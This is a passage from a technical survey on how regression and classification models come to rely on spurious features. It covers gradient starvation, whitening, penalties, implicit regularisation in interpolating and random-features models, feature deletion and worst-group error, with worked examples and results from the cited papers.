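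Continued training removes this reliance. C peaks at about t = 1.4, falls to 0.05 by t = 10 and to below 0.01 by t = 20, as the short axis catches up. On squared loss the directions do not interact, so progress along the long axis leaves the error along the short axis exactly where it was, ready for later steps to correct. (With finite data, those later steps also fit noise.)

### Gradient starvation under logistic loss

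Classifiers usually train on logistic loss, where this independence breaks down. The loss on one example is log(1 + exp(−m)), where the margin m is the model's output multiplied by the label of 1 or −1. The example's contribution to the gradient has the factor

1/(1 + exp(m)),

which is the probability the model gives to the wrong class. It is 0.5 at m = 0 and 0.05 at m = 3. Once s alone classifies a boat on water confidently, that picture contributes almost nothing to the gradient, and so almost nothing to the learning of x.

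*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name gradient starvation for this effect and described how the most frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues restated the effect in terms of feature strength. They approximated a very wide neural network by a model that is linear in its parameters and took its features from a singular value decomposition, which splits the data into perpendicular directions of different strengths. They defined one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained model's response to the second.

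The paper proves that this happens for two features of unequal strength when some examples contain both. The proof assumes logistic loss with a small squared penalty, weak coupling between the features and an approximation to the training dynamics. It establishes the direction of the effect in this simplified case, but not its size in a real network.

Their illustration uses two classes of points in a plane and a network with 500 hidden units. When the classes overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When a small shift opened a gap of 0.1 between the classes, the network relied almost entirely on the horizontal coordinate and drew its boundary close to the points. Longer training, weight decay (a squared penalty on the parameters), dropout and a different optimiser all failed to restore the curved boundary. With squared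 loss, by contrast, more training eventually fits the neglected direction.

Pezeshki and colleagues note that starvation can also help, because ignoring the weaker features prevents overfitting if the dominant feature remains reliable at test time. When starvation does harm, they propose spectral decoupling, which penalises the squared outputs instead of the squared coefficients. In their linear approximation, this removes the coupling between training examples that leads to starvation.

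### Whitening the inputs of a linear probe

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) try to remove the cause of the preference for high variance in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. Their probes are linear classifiers, unlike the regressions of the previous section. If a linear boundary can separate the training classes, unpenalised logistic regression trained by gradient descent approaches the direction of the max-margin classifier. This classifier has the shortest coefficient vector w that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

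To see which features a short w favours, write the sample covariance of the inputs as UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are the eigenvectors and Λ holds the eigenvalues ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on. Call an input vector z, and define

z̃ = Λ^(−1/2)Uᵀz and a = Λ^(1/2)Uᵀw.

The new inputs z̃ are whitened: they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The outputs are unchanged, because aᵀz̃ = wᵀz. The squared length of w, however, becomes

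‖w‖² = Σ a_k²/ℓ_k.

Each a_k measures how much the output varies because of direction k, and the penalty on that variation has weight 1/ℓ_k. In the running example with equal variances, the weight is 0.56 along the long axis and 5 along the short axis, which is the direction that separates x from s. The same amount of output variation is therefore penalised nine times as heavily along the short axis.

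The same algebra applies to a fixed penalty λ‖w‖². In both logistic and ridge regression, direction k contributes λa_k²/ℓ_k to the penalty. Fitting the model to z̃ instead replaces Σ a_k²/ℓ_k with Σ a_k², which weights every direction equally. With unlimited data, ridge regression on whitened inputs gives the coefficients θ/(1 + τ). At τ = 0.6, the running example has a weight of 0.625 on x and exactly 0 on s. The penalty still shrinks the coefficients, but it no longer moves weight from x to s.

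Scaling each input to variance 1 (standardisation) is not enough. The inputs of the original running example already have variance 1, but because they are correlated, their eigenvalues are still 1.8 and 0.2. Holstege and colleagues also show that, for a linear model with centred inputs, spectral decoupling with a target output of zero is equivalent to a squared penalty on whitened inputs, although the two methods have different motivations.

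### What whitening achieves in theory and on benchmarks

Theorem 1 of Holstege and colleagues gives the weights of the whitened max-margin classifier in a synthetic problem. The label g is 1 or −1, with equal numbers of each. A spurious attribute matches the label with a fixed probability and has correlation r with it. The core feature is g plus noise of variance η², and the spurious feature is γ times the attribute plus noise of the same variance, so γ sets its scale. There are also q inputs of pure noise with total variance T. As the number of samples n and q grow together, with q/n approaching a constant ψ above 1, the weights approach

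- core feature: (ζ − r²)/(ζ² − r²),
- spurious feature: rη²/(γ(ζ² − r²)),
- noise inputs, squared length divided by n: ψη²(ζ − r²)/((ψ − 1)T(ζ² − r²)),

where ζ = 1 + η². The scale γ appears only as a divisor of the spurious weight. Multiplying s by ten divides its weight by ten and leaves its influence on the output unchanged, so high variance no longer earns extra use.

In the simulations, the attribute matches the label in 90 per cent of training cases, so r = 0.8. With γ = 5 and η = 0.1, the core weight tends to 0.97 and the spurious weight to 0.004, or 0.02 after multiplying by γ. This 0.02 is the weight that ordinary least squares would give s with unlimited data. It is positive because the core feature is a noisy reading of the label, so s adds a little information.

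The experiment is too small for the limit to be a close approximation. The proof shows that, with more noise inputs than samples, whitening turns the max-margin classifier into the minimum-norm interpolator of the labels on the original inputs. With 1,000 samples, about 2,000 noise inputs and T = 400, the pre-limit formula behaves like ridge regression on the two features with a penalty of about 0.2. The core weight is then about 0.64, and the spurious weight is 0.28 after multiplying by γ. The core feature still outweighs the spurious feature s when they disagree, but s has considerable influence.

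Holstege and colleagues tested their probes on data in which the attribute matched the label half the time. The whitened probe had nearly perfect accuracy, including in the worst group, when there were fewer noise inputs than samples. It was less accurate when there were more, but still far more accurate than a probe on the raw inputs.

On real data they fine-tuned a network, extracted its last internal layer and fitted a penalised logistic regression with and without whitening. The benchmarks were:

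- Waterbirds, the bird task described earlier, with only 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 training images;
- CelebA, where hair colour is the label and gender the spurious attribute;
- MultiNLI, where the label is the logical relation between two sentences and the spurious attribute is a negation word.

On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over standardisation. On CelebA, it also gave a statistically significant improvement over both. Average accuracy across groups rose on both image benchmarks, so losses in other groups did not cancel out the worst-group gains. On MultiNLI, whitening made no significant difference.

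To check this explanation, Holstege and colleagues computed the Rayleigh quotient, wᵀΣ̂w/wᵀw, for each fitted classifier, where w contains the coefficients and Σ̂ is the sample covariance. The quotient is high when the coefficients point along high-variance directions. In the running example it is 1 for the correct rule and 1.64 for the ridge solution at τ = 0.6. Whitening lowered it on all three benchmarks, as the theory predicts, but did not improve accuracy on MultiNLI. They suggest that negation words may not be a simple feature and may be useful for the task. Standardisation also lowered the quotient, yet on Waterbirds, where whitening brought the largest gain, it gave a worst-group accuracy about ten points below that of the unprocessed inputs. Reducing reliance on high-variance directions is therefore not enough to make a classifier robust.

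Whitening helps less when added to methods that already target spurious correlations. It improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when combined with two methods that refit the last layer on balanced or reweighted validation data, but made no significant difference on the other two benchmarks. It lowered worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by 0.8 points when combined with a method that removes suspect coordinates of the representation.

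### When whitening does harm

Whitening divides each direction by its standard deviation, so a direction with an eigenvalue near zero is multiplied by a very large number. Near-zero sample eigenvalues are common when the number of inputs is close to the number of samples, and many of them are due to chance. In the synthetic problem, whitening with the raw sample covariance performed poorly at q = n because the classifier could use the inflated noise to fit the minority examples. The factor ψ/(ψ − 1) in the theorem grows without limit as q approaches n. Holstege and colleagues mostly used a corrected covariance estimate that adjusts each eigenvalue, which avoids the most severe inflation. The correction made no significant difference on the benchmarks.

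Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) raise a more basic objection in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*. They studied models whose first layer connects every input to every unit and starts from random weights with no preferred direction. When such a model is trained by gradient descent, its predictions depend on the inputs only through the inner products between examples, which measure how similar each pair is. Whitening makes these similarities less informative.

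In the extreme case, there are at least as many input features as examples, and the modeller whitens training and test data together. Every pair of different examples then has an inner product of zero, so the predictions on test examples carry no information about their labels. If the modeller computes the whitening transformation from the training data alone, the model can still generalise a little by interpolating between training examples.

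When there are more examples than inputs, whitening removes only some of the information. Wadia and colleagues count how many numbers are enough to summarise the input data without changing what the trained model can predict. For 200 inputs and 400 examples, their formulas give 60,100 numbers before whitening and 40,000 after. With 10,000 examples, the reduction is only about 1 per cent, which agrees with their conclusion that whitening does little harm when examples far outnumber inputs.

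For linear regression, they trace the harm from whitening to the order of learning. Gradient descent normally fits high-variance directions first, so if these hold the signal and the low-variance ones hold noise, stopping early captures the signal without fitting the noise. On whitened data, it fits all directions at the same speed. The final least-squares solution is the same with or without whitening, so whitening harms only models that stop early or use a penalty.

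In the running example, whitening the inputs raises ridge regression's lowest in-distribution loss from 0.39 to 0.45 (at λ = 0.25). These figures are for two samples per input, as in the previous section, and whitening with the sample covariance. Ridge regression on the whitened inputs multiplies every least-squares coefficient by 1/(1 + λ). Its expected C is zero at any penalty, but it can no longer suppress noise selectively along the short axis.

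Wadia et al. and Holstege et al. thus agree that whitening removes a linear model's preference for high-variance directions, and that whether this helps depends on what those directions contain. Holstege et al. acknowledge that their method assumes the simple features are the spurious ones. The training inputs cannot confirm this assumption, because x and s could swap variances without changing how well either predicts the label.

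### Penalties aimed at known shortcuts

A modeller who knows which input is spurious can penalise that input more heavily. Multiplying the penalty on the weight of s by k is equivalent to dividing the variance of s by k. The table above therefore covers the case k = 4, where C falls from 0.20 to 0.08 at τ = 0.6. An extremely heavy penalty on s brings C close to zero, although x is still penalised.

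*Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) examines the harder case in which the modeller knows only some of the causal features. The remaining inputs mix unknown causal features with shortcuts. A common approach penalises the squared or absolute coefficients of every input except the known causal features. Another, causal effect regularisation, penalises each coefficient in inverse proportion to its input's estimated causal effect on the label.

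A squared penalty can increase the weight on a shortcut, although Hong and colleagues state that it can only shrink it. In the running example, if x is one of the unknown causal features, the weight on s is 0 without a penalty and 0.25 at τ = 0.6. Their proof's argument holds for coefficients along eigenvectors, which all shrink, but the weight on s combines two of these coefficients, and they shrink by different amounts.

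The paper's simulations agree with the counterexample. They used two known causal features, two unknown ones and one shortcut. When the shortcut was correlated only with the known features, every method removed it, because the model could shift the weight to inputs that carried no penalty. When the shortcut was also correlated with the unknown features, the squared penalty spread weight across the shortcut and the unknown features, which increased the model's dependence on the shortcut. The absolute penalty, which favours solutions with few non-zero weights, put all the weight on the shortcut, because it could replace both unknown features.

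Only causal effect regularisation succeeded in that case, but the effect estimates it used already identified the shortcut. Hong and colleagues set the estimated effect to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for the other variables. An inaccurate estimate could make the method heavily penalise a causal feature instead.

A penalty that removes a shortcut can also remove causal features. On a version of MultiNLI in which negation words matched the label in training and contradicted it at test time, penalties above 0.01 reduced the weights on the shortcut but also reduced predictive performance. On coloured digits with a similar reversal, a suitable penalty worked well. In the notation of the running example, the difference is whether the penalised inputs include part of x. If they do, that part is subject to ordinary ridge regression.

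### Other definitions of simplicity

The eigenvalue definition of simplicity depends on units. Recording s in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by 10,000 and makes it count as far simpler, though its relation to the label is unchanged. This dependence is appropriate for explaining ridge regression and gradient descent, which respond to units in the same way, but the definition explains less well what makes a pattern in an image easy to learn.

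The original account of gradient starvation is based on a feature's frequency, which is closely related to its variance. A feature that equals 1 in a fraction f of the examples and 0 in the rest has variance f(1 − f), so among features present in fewer than half the examples, more frequent features have higher variance. Above one half, variance falls as frequency rises. A feature present in every example has zero variance, so a linear model cannot use it after centring.

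Bombari and Mondelli also describe two definitions of simplicity that do not depend on variance. In one, Shah and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's difficulty by the fewest straight segments a boundary needs to separate the classes. A feature that separates them at a single threshold is simple by this measure, and rescaling s from variance 0.25 to variance 4 does not change that, although it quadruples C in ridge regression. A high-variance feature can also be less simple by this measure. For example, a feature that takes the values −10 and 10 in one class and 0 in the other has a large variance, but separating the classes takes two thresholds. If −10 and 10 are equally common, the feature's covariance with the label is zero, and a linear model ignores it despite its variance.

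Morwani and colleagues (2023) study networks with one hidden layer and define simplicity by the rank of a projection of the input that leaves the network's output nearly unchanged. A network is simple if it depends on only a few directions of its input, regardless of the variance along them. Any linear model with a single output depends on exactly one direction, so a model that uses x alone, one that uses s alone and one that mixes the two all have rank 1. Rank can therefore show that a network ignores most of its input, but not whether it relies on the boat or the water.

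## Interpolating models and their implicit penalty

Ordinary least squares had C = 0 on average only because samples outnumbered inputs. When inputs outnumber samples, gradient descent started from zero reaches the minimum-norm interpolator. This solution shrinks the coefficients even without an explicit penalty, and shrinks them more in directions with little variance.

### Where the implicit penalty comes from

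Suppose first that the labels contain no noise, so that G = Zθ. The minimum-norm interpolator is then

w = Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹Zθ = Πθ,

where Π is the projection onto the span of the training inputs. The n samples span only n of the 2d dimensions, and w has no component outside that span. Since the samples vary most along the high-variance eigenvectors, their span lies closer to those eigenvectors, and the projection keeps more of θ along them. Label noise adds a random term with mean zero, which leaves the average of C unchanged.

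A projection onto n dimensions has trace n. The matching ridge penalty τ is therefore the one whose retained fractions, v/(v + τ) for each eigenvector, add up to n:

tr[Σ(Σ + τI)⁻¹] = n.

The equation for the effective penalty gives the same condition. As λ goes to 0 in

λ = τ · (1 − (1/n) tr[Σ(Σ + τI)⁻¹]),

either τ or the bracket has to vanish. With fewer inputs than samples the trace can never reach n, so the bracket stays positive and τ goes to 0. With more inputs than samples, a very small τ would make the bracket negative, so τ stops at the positive value where the bracket is zero.

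Han and Xu call this value the implicit regularisation. They prove that it stays away from zero when inputs outnumber samples by a fixed proportion, and that τ rises with λ at a decreasing rate. In this regime, their comparison with the Gaussian sequence model holds down to λ = 0 as long as the labels contain some noise.

### The running example with twice as many inputs as samples

Let the total number of inputs, 2d, be 2n, so that there are as many pairs as samples. The eigenvalues are 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ, each repeated n times, and the condition on the trace becomes

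(1 + ρ)/(1 + ρ + τ) + (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ + τ) = 1.

Multiplying out gives

2(1 − ρ²) + 2τ = (1 − ρ²) + 2τ + τ²,

and hence τ² = 1 − ρ². This is exactly the penalty at which C peaks, whatever the value of ρ. For ρ = 0.8 the implicit penalty is 0.6 and C is 0.2. The coincidence also holds for every variance v of the spurious feature, since both the implicit penalty and the peak are then at √(v(1 − ρ²)).

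This follows from the formula for C in the limit λ → 0 and is not a separate theorem. It describes the average, and with 100 pairs C would vary around 0.2 with a standard deviation of about 0.04.

The table repeats the calculation for other ratios of inputs to samples, always with λ = 0 and many pairs.

| Inputs per sample (2d/n) | Implicit penalty τ | Weight on x | Weight on s | C | In-distribution loss L |
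|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1.25 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 1.52 |
| 1.5 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 2.44 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 8.39 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 1.14 |

When there are more inputs than samples, the weight on x is n/(2d). A researcher who starts with ten inputs per sample and keeps collecting data would see C rise from 0.06 to 0.20 before it fell to zero. The rise comes from larger model outputs rather than more confusion between x and s, since the ratio of the weight on s to the weight on x falls from 0.77 to 0.5 over the same period.

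The loss grows without limit as the number of inputs per sample approaches one. Near this point, the interpolator fits the label noise with very large coefficients. At 1.25 inputs per sample, the loss is 1.52, which is higher than the loss of 1.25 for a model that always predicts zero.

An explicit penalty has a different effect here than in a regression with plenty of samples. At two inputs per sample, τ is already at the value that maximises C, so any positive λ moves τ past that value and lowers C. The best λ for in-distribution loss is 0.5, which lowers the loss from 0.97 to 0.75 and C from 0.20 to 0.17. The trade-off between loss and C disappears, though mostly because the outputs are smaller. The weight on s falls only to 0.21, while the weight on x falls to 0.33.

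In some problems, a model needs no penalty beyond the implicit one. Hastie and colleagues studied a latent space model, in which hidden variables drive both the inputs and the label. With many more inputs than samples, the best explicit penalty went to zero even though the labels were noisy. *Just Interpolate* (2018) reports something similar for kernel ridge regression, which predicts from a measure of similarity between examples. On pairs of handwritten digits, the lowest test error often came with no explicit penalty. In the running example, by contrast, half of the signal lies along low-variance directions, and the best λ is never zero.

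Han and Xu describe an explanation from earlier research for such cases. If the signal lies in a few high-variance directions, the many remaining directions can add roughly the same constant to each diagonal entry of ZZᵀ and almost nothing elsewhere, much as ridge regression does by adding nλI. A wide model can produce such a constant from very few inputs.

### A wide random-features model behaves like ridge regression

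Bombari and Mondelli turned to wide models because two-layer networks trained with almost no penalty still relied on s, whereas unpenalised linear regression with enough samples does not. They analysed the random-features model,

f(z) = φ(Vz)ᵀw.

Here z = (x, s) is the full input with 2d entries, φ is the activation function, and V is a fixed matrix with p rows, whose entries are independent normal draws with variance 1/(2d). From here on, p is the width. Ridge regression with penalty λ determines the coefficients w.

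Two numbers summarise the activation. For a standard normal u, write

φ(u) = μ₁u + φ̃(u),

where μ₁u is the best linear approximation and φ̃ is what it leaves over. Let μ̃² be the variance of that remainder. The ratio μ̃²/μ₁² measures how non-linear the function is. It is 0 for a straight line, about 0.07 for tanh, and 0.57 for a tanh so steep that it is nearly a step.

Theorem 2 of Bombari and Mondelli states that, for a new test input, the prediction of the random-features model is close to that of ordinary ridge regression on z with the penalty

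λ̃ = 2μ̃²d/(μ₁²n) + 2dλ/(μ₁²p).

When λ = 0, the model fits its training data exactly, but the first term remains. A wide interpolating model therefore predicts like a linear model with a positive penalty.

The theorem requires the following:

- φ is non-linear and odd, has bounded slope, and has μ₁ ≠ 0.
- The width p grows faster than n(log n)⁴, though no faster than some power of n.
- The sample size n grows in proportion to d.
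- The inputs have mean 0, total variance 2d and light tails in a strong sense. The labels have light tails but need not be a linear function of the inputs.

The test input may come from a distribution with a different covariance, which is necessary for calculating C because its hybrid inputs do not follow the training distribution. Earlier equivalence results matched only the training and test losses of the two models, but models with equal losses can still rely on s to different degrees.

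### The three steps of the proof

Let Φ be the matrix of random features for the training data, with one row per example. The model's predictions depend on the inverse of ΦΦᵀ + nλI, where each entry of ΦΦᵀ measures the similarity between two training examples. *Just Interpolate* draws on El Karoui's 2010 result that kernel matrices in high dimension are close to a linear kernel matrix plus a multiple of the identity. The proof starts from a version of this result.

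Step 1 shows that, with high probability,

ΦΦᵀ/p ≈ μ₁² ZZᵀ/(2d) + μ̃²I.

Two different training inputs are nearly orthogonal in high dimension. The linear parts of their features still overlap a little, and these overlaps carry the information about the label. The non-linear parts overlap much less, because their overlaps depend on higher powers of a small number. The only significant non-linear overlap is that of each example with itself, which is always μ̃².

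In effect, each training example gets a feature that almost no other input shares. The model can use this feature to fit whatever the linear part does not, including the noise.

Step 2 shows that φ̃ contributes almost nothing to the output on a new input, because the new input does not share those private features. The prediction is therefore approximately μ₁zᵀVᵀw.

Step 3 shows that the non-linear part of Φ also drops out of Vᵀw, so that the output is approximately

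(μ₁²p/2d) · zᵀZᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + nλI)⁻¹G.

Substituting the approximation from step 1 and dividing through by μ₁²p/(2d) gives zᵀZᵀ(ZZᵀ + nλ̃I)⁻¹G, which is the ridge prediction with penalty λ̃.

The result is asymptotic, and its error bound is weak at any realistic size. The bound contains the term (log d)^(3/2)/d^(1/8), which, ignoring constants, falls below 1 only when d exceeds about 10²⁰. As with the linear regression theorem, the support for using the formula at ordinary sizes comes from simulation.

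### Tanh and a nearly linear activation

Bombari and Mondelli tested the formula on Gaussian data with d = 400, n = 2,000 and a width of 20,000. They compared tanh with a nearly linear function, u + 0.1h₃(u), where h₃(u) = (u³ − 3u)/√6. For this function μ̃²/μ₁² is 0.01. (Its slope is unbounded, so the theorem does not strictly cover it.)

With λ = 0, C was clearly positive for tanh and close to zero for the nearly linear function. They estimated λ̃ at roughly 0.05 and 0.005, respectively. A more exact evaluation gives 0.03 and 0.004, which correspond to a C of about 0.11 and 0.02 for the covariance in their simulation. Both models had the same width, the same data and zero training error, so they differed in their reliance on s because of the shape of the activation.

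C fell to zero at a smaller λ for tanh. This agrees with the second term of the formula, where tanh's smaller μ₁ gives the same λ almost three times the weight.

In the running example with n = 4d, unpenalised linear regression has C = 0 and a loss of 0.50. A very wide tanh model with no penalty has λ̃ = 0.037, which gives C = 0.08 and a loss of 0.41. A nearly step-shaped activation would give C = 0.19. When the inputs also outnumber the samples, two implicit penalties combine. At 2d = 2n, the tanh model has τ = 0.92 rather than 0.6, which is slightly past the peak and gives C = 0.19.

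### What the formula implies about width

At a fixed positive λ, increasing the width p lowers λ̃, because p appears only in the denominator of the second term. As p grows, λ̃ falls towards 2μ̃²d/(μ₁²n), which depends on the activation and the ratio d/n. At λ = 0, λ̃ does not depend on p.

Part of this dependence on width comes from how the features are scaled. Bombari and Mondelli penalise the coefficients of unscaled features, so a wider model can produce the same output with smaller coefficients and a smaller penalty. If they divided the features by √p, as many researchers do, p would disappear from the second term too.

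The theorem covers only widths far above n. Its condition is asymptotic, but with 2,000 samples n(log n)⁴ is about 6.7 million, more than 300 times the width in the simulation. The result therefore compares very wide random-features models with unpenalised linear regression on the same inputs. It does not show that these models rely more on s than narrower ones do.

Theory for finite widths suggests that, on average, the narrower model can rely on s more. In *Implicit Regularization of Random Feature Models*, Jacot, Simsek and colleagues (2020) fix a training set and average the predictions over the random draw of the features. They scale the features by 1/√p and assume each is drawn from a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of points are jointly normal. The averaged model is close to kernel ridge regression with a penalty above λ, and this penalty falls steadily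 to λ as the width grows. With no explicit penalty and a width of at least n, the averaged prediction does not depend on the width.

Combining their equation with the linear approximation from step 1 gives a rough estimate of the average C for the running example with n = 4d and tanh. It is about 0.17 at width n/2, where the model is too narrow to fit all its training labels, and about 0.08 at every width from n upwards. These figures are only indicative because the two results were proved under different assumptions. But limiting the number of random features evidently acts as a penalty itself, and widening the model removes it.

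The variance around the average is large near p = n. Jacot and colleagues show that an unpenalised model of this width depends heavily on which random features are drawn, and that the variance shrinks as the model becomes much wider. Results for squared loss and an average C also don't show how width affects the error in particular groups, which can rise with model size in classifiers.

### Deleting the spurious feature

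If s is known, the simplest remedy is to delete it before training. This makes C zero, but the minimum-norm solution on the remaining inputs may be worse.

In the running example with 2d = 2n, removing the spurious block s leaves d = n core inputs, one per sample. The in-distribution loss, which was 0.97 with s, then grows without limit. Hastie and colleagues note that an explicit penalty smooths out this kind of peak. Here, with the best λ in each case, removing s lowers the loss from 0.75 to 0.64. The damage from removing s in this example therefore comes from label noise and the missing penalty.

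Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, found a form of harm that does not need noise. In their model the core inputs determine both the label and a single spurious feature exactly:

g = βᵀx and s = δᵀx.

Removing s can make the model worse even though s adds no information to x. There are fewer samples than core inputs, so the training data leave some coefficients undetermined, and the minimum-norm solution sets them differently when s is present.

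Let Π now be the projection onto the span of the core inputs in the training data. Without s, the fitted coefficients are Πβ, and every direction outside the span gets zero. With s available, the shortest solution gives it the weight

w = βᵀΠδ / (1 + δᵀΠδ)

and reduces the core coefficients to Πβ − wΠδ. Because s equals δᵀx, the same predictions come from using x alone with the coefficients

Πβ + w(I − Π)δ.

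In the unseen directions, the model with s therefore uses w times the coefficients of the spurious feature. Whether this is more accurate than using zero depends on how closely wδ matches β in those directions.

Khani and Liang's main theorem makes this exact. Let Σ′ be the covariance of the core inputs in the test data, or in one group of it, and let M = (I − Π)Σ′(I − Π). Deleting s raises the error if and only if w has the same sign as βᵀMδ and

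|w| < 2|βᵀMδ| / (δᵀMδ).

The sign condition requires the relationship between β and δ to have the same sign in the unseen directions as in the seen ones. The inequality rules out a weight on s so large that it overshoots. Both conditions depend on the test covariance, so deleting s can help one group and hurt another.

### A three-input example

Suppose g = 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ and s = x₁ + 2x₂ − 2x₃, and let the only training example be x = (1, 0, 0), for which s = 1 and g = 2. Without s, the shortest solution has coefficients (2, 0, 0). With s, a model can give x₁ and s a weight of 1 each, which reduces the squared length from 4 to 2. Substituting the formula for s gives the coefficients (2, 2, −2) on x₁, x₂ and x₃.

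The second coefficient is now exactly right, although the training example contained no information about it, and the third is further from the truth than zero would have been. In a group where only x₂ varies, with variance 1, the expected squared error is 0 with s and 4 without it. In a group where only x₃ varies, it is 16 with s and 4 without. (Khani and Liang's commentary on this example exchanges the two inputs.)

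### Balanced data do not settle the matter

A common precaution is to balance the data, so that every label occurs equally often with every value of s. Khani and Liang prove that a model trained on balanced data can still use s, and that deleting s can still do harm. Unless the labels are an exact multiple of s, there are training inputs and two test sets, all with the same pairs of s and g, for which deleting s raises the error on one test set and lowers it on the other.

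The reason is visible when w is written in terms of the training data. With S the column of spurious values and Z here containing only the core inputs,

w = Sᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹G / (1 + Sᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹S).

Balance makes SᵀG zero, but the matrix in the middle gives examples different weights, and the weighted sum can still be positive.

A small case has five core inputs and four training examples, one for each combination of g = ±1 and s = ±1. Each example has a different non-zero core input, which equals 1 if g and s agree and √2 if they differ. Its other core inputs are 0, and the fifth is 0 in every example. The numerator of w is then 1 + 1 − ½ − ½ = 1 and the denominator is 1 + 3 = 4, so s gets a weight of 0.25 although it is uncorrelated with the label. The examples where g and s agree have shorter inputs and need larger coefficients, so using s to help fit them shortens the solution most.

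Suppose that the fifth input has a coefficient of 1 in both g and s. We can build a test set from the training examples by raising the fifth input by 1 and lowering by 1 the input that was active when g = s = 1. This changes neither g nor s, so the test set is also perfectly balanced. The model with s gives the fifth input an implicit coefficient of 0.25 and has a squared error of 0.5625 on every example. The model without s gives it a coefficient of 0 and has a squared error of 1.

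If the fifth input had a coefficient of −1 in s, its implicit coefficient would be −0.25. On a correspondingly balanced test set, the error would be 1.56 with s and still 1 without it. A modeller therefore cannot determine which of these cases applies from a table of how often s and g occur together.

Khani and Liang also consider several spurious features. If two of them are positively related in the training data, removing one raises the weight on the other. In their example with one training case, removing the second feature raises the weight on the first from 2/3 to 1.

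### Self-training as a remedy

Deletion always wins by one criterion. If an adversary may set s to the worst possible value for each test case, Khani and Liang prove that the model without s has the lower error. Their remedy tries to combine this robustness with the accuracy of the model that uses s:

1. Train a model on the labelled data with s included.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled examples.
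3. Train a second model without s on both sets together.

In the noiseless linear setting, with more independent unlabelled examples than core inputs, the second model's coefficients are exactly Πβ + w(I − Π)δ. Its predictions match the first model's as long as s = δᵀx, and do not change when s alone changes.

The second model also keeps the first one's errors. In the three-input example, its coefficient on x₃ is still −2, while the true value is 2. Its C is zero because s is no longer an input, even though s determined one of its coefficients. C detects direct use of s at test time, so a modeller could not use it to find an error that s caused in the weights on x.

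Khani and Liang tested deletion and self-training on three datasets, each with 500 or 1,000 labelled examples. In Double-MNIST, each image joins two handwritten digits. The label is the left digit, and the spurious feature is the class of the right digit, which matches the left 90 per cent of the time. In the CelebA photographs, the label is whether a person wears lipstick, and the spurious feature is whether they wear earrings. In the Wikipedia comments, the label is toxicity, and the spurious features are identity terms such as "gay". The table gives accuracy in per cent.

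| Data and group | With s | Without s | Self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-MNIST, all | 92.7 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| Digits match | 96.6 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| Digits differ | 53.4 | 64.1 | 56.7 |
| CelebA, all | 83.5 | 82.5 | 83.2 |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 85.4 | 82.0 | 83.4 |
| Earrings only | 33.3 | 59.1 | 58.7 |
| Lipstick only | 79.6 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| Both | 95.0 | 84.1 | 85.2 |
| Toxic comments, all | 90.1 | 89.0 | 89.6 |

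Deleting s lowered overall accuracy by about one percentage point or less, but accuracy for individual groups changed much more. It rose by 26 points for people wearing only earrings and fell by 40 points for toxic comments containing the word "gay". With s set to its worst value for each case, the accuracy of the models that used s fell to 47.3 per cent on the digits, 66.7 per cent on the photographs and 74.9 per cent on the comments.

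A small loss of overall accuracy from removing s is weak evidence for the theorem, since a feature correlated with the label usually helps on data from the training distribution. Double-MNIST gives better evidence because the left digit is always visible and determines the label, so the model without s has all the information it needs. The gap between the two models narrowed as the number of labelled images grew, which is consistent with more examples leaving fewer unseen directions for s to fill in.

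Self-training recovered most of the lost accuracy on the two image datasets and about half of it on the comments. Khani and Liang attribute part of the remaining loss on the comments to biased labels, which unlabelled data cannot correct. The results for the CelebA groups differ from the linear theory's prediction that the self-trained model will match the model with s. Among people wearing only earrings, the self-trained model's accuracy was 58.7 per cent, close to that of the model without s, so in this non-linear case it did not inherit the largest error.

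## Classifiers that memorise the minority examples

With squared loss, widening a random-features model past the number of samples left its average reliance on s unchanged. Classifiers can behave differently. When Sagawa and colleagues trained increasingly large image classifiers on data with a spurious correlation in 2020, average test error fell but worst-group error rose. Many later studies have tested how far this finding extends.

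### Larger models and the smallest group

In the CelebA task of predicting hair colour, blond men are the smallest group, at less than 1 per cent of the training photographs. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ten-layer image network on this task and varied its width from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they computed random features from the output of a fixed pre-trained network and fitted an unpenalised logistic regression to them.

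All these models minimised a reweighted loss,

(1/n) Σ ℓ_i / p_i,

where ℓ_i is the logistic loss on example i and p_i is the share of the training data that belongs to its group. Every group then has the same total weight. Each of the 56 waterbirds on land, for example, counts about 86 times as much as in a plain average. The method needs group labels in training but not at test time.

| Data and model | Worst-group training error (%) | Worst-group test error (%) |
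|---|---|---|
| CelebA, width 1 | 12.4 | 25.6 |
| CelebA, wide enough to fit all training data | 0 | over 60 |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7 | 26.6 |
| Waterbirds, enough features to fit all training data | 0 | 42.4 at best |

In the large models, the smallest group had the highest test error even though the models classified all its training examples correctly. Sagawa and colleagues call this memorising, meaning that the model fits the minority examples through patterns that do not hold in new cases.

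Without reweighting, worst-group error stayed above 50 per cent on CelebA and near 44 per cent on Waterbirds for models of every size, although the largest models had the lowest average errors, 4.6 and 4.2 per cent. The experiments therefore show that reweighting helps a small model and that most or all of this benefit disappears in a large one. They are not evidence that size harms a classifier trained without reweighting.

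### Why the weights stop mattering

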